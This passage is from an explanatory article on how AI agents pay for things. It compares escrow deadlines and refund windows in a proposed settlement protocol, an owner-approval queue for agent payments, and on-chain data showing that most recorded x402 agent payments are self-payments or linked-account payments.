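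The Agentic Settlement Protocol, which Mohammadkhani and his co-authors published as a draft on August 31, 2026, tries to solve both problems. The operator's software first asks the hotel to hold the room. It then sets three deadlines, in this order:

- The issue deadline is the last moment at which the software will tell the hotel to confirm the booking.
- The escrow expiry is the moment from which the buyer can reclaim the money.
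- The inventory expiry is the moment at which the hotel releases the room.

A safety margin separates the hotel's deadline for confirming the room from the escrow's expiry. The proposed settings allow 60 seconds to send the payment instruction, 120 seconds for it to enter a block, 30 seconds for differences between clocks, and the time the blockchain needs to make the payment final, for a total of less than five minutes. Without the margin, the hotel could confirm the room one minute before the escrow expired, and the buyer could reclaim the money before the hotel received it. If a payment is delayed beyond the margin, the buyer gets the money back and the operator has to pay the hotel.

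Two more periods begin when the operator pays the hotel. During the challenge window, typically 24 hours for travel, the buyer can present evidence that the booking doesn't exist or doesn't match the hotel's records, and an arbiter can order a refund. The refund window lasts 30 days or until the hotel's cancellation period ends, whichever is later. During this window, the operator refunds whatever the hotel's rules allow.

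Neither period gives the owner a right to reject an agent's poor choice. The protocol comes closest with freelance work, where the seller isn't paid until the buyer accepts the result or an arbiter rules. But if the agent decides whether to accept, it may approve its own mistake.

### One hotel booking, with dates

Suppose that on March 1 at 10:00 a.m. an agent asks for a $600 refundable room for the nights of April 10 to 12. The hotel agrees to hold the room until 6:00 p.m. and allows free cancellation until April 8. The operator sets the issue deadline for 5:45 p.m. and the escrow expiry for 5:55 p.m. The agent accepts the offer at 10:05 a.m., and $600 in stablecoins moves into escrow.

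If all goes well, the hotel confirms the booking at 10:20 a.m. and the operator pays the hotel within minutes. The challenge window closes the next morning. The refund window closes on April 8, the owner arrives two days later, and the hotel keeps the money. If the hotel had never confirmed, the operator would have voided the payment, or the owner could have reclaimed it from 5:55 p.m. onward.

For travel, the protocol therefore treats the confirmed booking, not the stay, as the delivery. If the owner arrives on April 10 and the hotel has no room for her, both windows have already closed. She may still have a legal claim against the hotel, but the escrow can't pay it. If she had paid by card, she could dispute the charge for a service she never received, and the 120-day limit for doing so could run from the date of the stay.

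Suppose the owner notices on March 20 that the agent booked the wrong week. She cancels. Because the room was refundable, the hotel's system calculates a full refund under its own rules, and the operator returns $600. The table compares this with the $540 non-refundable room, assuming the same times.

| Period | Refundable room, $600 | Non-refundable room, $540 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 10:05 to 10:20 a.m., while the money is in escrow | $600, if the operator voids the payment | $540, if the operator voids the payment |
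| From confirmation until April 8 | $600 | Nothing |
| After April 8 | Nothing from the escrow | Nothing from the escrow |

For the non-refundable room, the owner has 15 minutes to notice the mistake. If detection takes 24 hours on average, her chance of noticing in time is 1% under the exponential model.

The operator could give the owner more time by waiting until the 5:45 p.m. deadline to tell the hotel to confirm, instead of doing so at 10:20 a.m. The owner would then have 7 hours and 40 minutes, which would raise her chance of noticing to about 27%. Nobody else could take the room while she decides. However, the hotel would lose the chance to sell the room to someone else that day, so it might charge for a long hold or refuse one.

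### Who has to trust the operator

A buyer who uses this protocol has to trust the operator to pay the hotel only after a real confirmation. The operator's software signs a receipt with the booking details and records a hash of the receipt on the blockchain. The receipt proves only that the operator claimed at a particular time that the hotel had accepted the booking, which makes a false claim easier to expose later. The escrow program prevents the operator from sending the money to an arbitrary account, and the operator can't stop the buyer from reclaiming it.

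The operator does part of what the merchant's bank does in a chargeback. A refund comes first from the hotel's account in the system, then from reserves and delayed payments, and finally from the operator's own pool. To keep that pool from running out, the operator limits how much refundable business each seller can have.

Agents make such limits harder to enforce because many can request offers at once. In an example from the specification, a seller has used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit when 100 agents each request a $1,000 offer. If the system checks the limit separately for each request, it could approve all 100 and reach $190,000. The specification therefore requires the system to reserve part of the limit as soon as it makes an offer.

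The system is still a design, and Mohammadkhani and his co-authors haven't yet measured how it performs. They work at XDC AI, which would be the first operator and collect fees. They plan to run thousands of simulated purchases with deliberate faults, such as a network failure just before a deadline. Even good results would show only that the deadlines work, because the tests don't involve owners, who would have to notice mistakes.

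### A 30-minute queue for human review

Another proposal puts the delay before the agent signs anything. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes software that checks each payment against rules the owner has set. The eight checks include the amount, the recipient, the time of day, the daily budget and whether this is the agent's first payment under the rule. A payment that passes goes ahead at once, while one that fails enters a queue for the owner to approve, change or reject. By default, the software rejects a request if the owner hasn't responded within 30 minutes.

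As in India's November draft, a payment fails if nobody approves it, so an owner who is asleep misses a good hotel rate but loses no money. She can also freeze the agent, which rejects everything in its queue and blocks new payments. Freezing can't recall a payment that the agent has already signed and sent.

The queue catches only mistakes that break a rule, so the owner might never see the non-refundable room booking. Overlapping rules can also weaken one another because a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. If the owner sets a $100 limit for everyday purchases and a $1,000 limit for emergencies, an ordinary $800 purchase could pass under the emergency rule unless she restricts that rule further.

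Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorized payments while stopping or questioning no more than 5% of legitimate ones. For an agent that makes 1,000 payments an hour, 5% would be about 50 review requests an hour. If each took four minutes, as answers did in the web-agent study, the owner would need more than three hours to review them, and most would expire first. Wang has built the software and proposes tests of these targets, but doesn't report results for them.

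### What agents have actually paid

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026. They totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. A looser count on the Solana blockchain added 49.5 million payments averaging about 18 cents.

Much of this activity doesn't look like real shopping. In 21% of the payments on Base, the money went back to the same account or moved around a closed loop. Another 64% went between accounts that Ling and colleagues could link, for example because the same source had funded them. Some of these payments may be a company's internal bookkeeping for real customers, but they aren't independent purchases. The remaining 15%, about 20.5 million payments, averaged 63 cents.

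Even that group may contain fake purchases. Only $188,000 of its $12.8 million demonstrably reached a seller in x402's main public catalog. Of the 811 recipients in the catalog, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

Inflating the payment count is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees. In November 2025, three accounts made about 27 million payments, almost all of them to themselves, and then stopped within two seconds of one another. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that monthly x402 volume peaked in late 2025 and has since fallen. The end of campaigns like the one in November probably explains part of the decline.

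It is hard to tell how many agents use escrow. Xiong and colleagues studied ERC-8004, a set of public registries where agents list themselves and receive reviews. On the Base blockchain, 669 reviews included proof of an x402 payment, and in 668 of them the money had gone to the same escrow program, which belongs to a marketplace where agents hire one another. The program pays the seller if the job succeeds and refunds the buyer if it fails or expires.

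The result shows that agents have used escrow hundreds of times, but the 99.9% figure can't be used to estimate the share of all agent payments that use it. Every job on that marketplace goes through the same program, and more than 99% of the reviews on Base had no proof of payment.

There is even less public data on card purchases by agents. Visa and Mastercard have announced live agent purchases, but these show only that a payment can go through.

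No card network, wallet provider or blockchain project seems to have published a dispute or refund rate for agent purchases. Anyone could calculate a refund rate for the marketplace escrow, because the program publicly records each release and refund. The inflated payment count would distort the same calculation for x402 as a whole. If real customers made only the 20.5 million unexplained payments, dividing their refunds by all 136.7 million payments would give a rate almost seven times too low.

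A low refund rate wouldn't show that agents rarely make mistakes, because a buyer using basic x402 has no right to a refund and few people would complain about a wasted tenth of a cent.

### Instant payments for data, windows for hotel rooms

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that machines need a way to make very small payments without a person involved. Card processors often charge a minimum fee of about 30 cents, which makes it impractical to buy a $0.001 weather forecast. Human review is also too expensive, since a four-minute review by someone earning $15 an hour costs $1, the price of 1,000 forecasts.

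The detection model leads to a similar conclusion. If 0.5% of payments are wrong and a 24-hour window catches 63% of the errors, the window saves an average of $1.89 on a $600 hotel room and a tenth of a cent on a 32-cent payment. Coinbase's facilitator charges a tenth of a cent per transaction after the first 1,000 each month, and escrow needs at least two transactions instead of one. If both incur this fee, the extra charge would cancel the saving on the 32-cent payment. The saving also assumes that the seller could take back what it had supplied, which is rarely possible with data or computing time.

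Small payments can add up to a large loss. An agent stuck in a loop that buys the same 32-cent report 1,000 times an hour spends $320 an hour. A refund window would be a poor remedy, because the seller did supply the reports. A spending limit of $20 a day would stop the agent after 62 purchases, in less than four minutes.

Without a right to a refund, buyers also depend more on choosing honest sellers, and the public reviews don't help much yet. Xiong and colleagues found that one fake review, costing about a quarter of a cent, could push a typical agent's score on Base above 90 out of 100. They flagged 91% of reviewers there as probably coordinated. A small deposit limits what a dishonest seller can take, whatever its score.

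The case for a window is much stronger for the hotel room, because the amount is large enough to justify a review and the hotel provides nothing until the stay, which is weeks away. Mohammadkhani and his co-authors make a similar distinction, with instant payments for data and computing and escrow for bookings and physical goods. They would profit from escrow, but Xu, who wants agents to hold money and trade without human owners, also proposes it when one agent hires another.

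Whether a purchase needs a refund window depends on more than its price. Suppose an agent buys a downloadable dataset for $200. Escrow can protect the buyer if the file never arrives. But a buyer who changes their mind can keep a copy, so the seller has good reason to refuse returns. Showing the owner a sample before the agent pays would probably help more than a week-long refund window.

An owner can apply these distinctions in the agent's wallet, for example by allowing instant payments of up to $5 and requiring a card or escrow for anything larger. The wallet would also need a daily limit on instant payments, since an agent could otherwise pay a $600 bill in 120 installments of $5.
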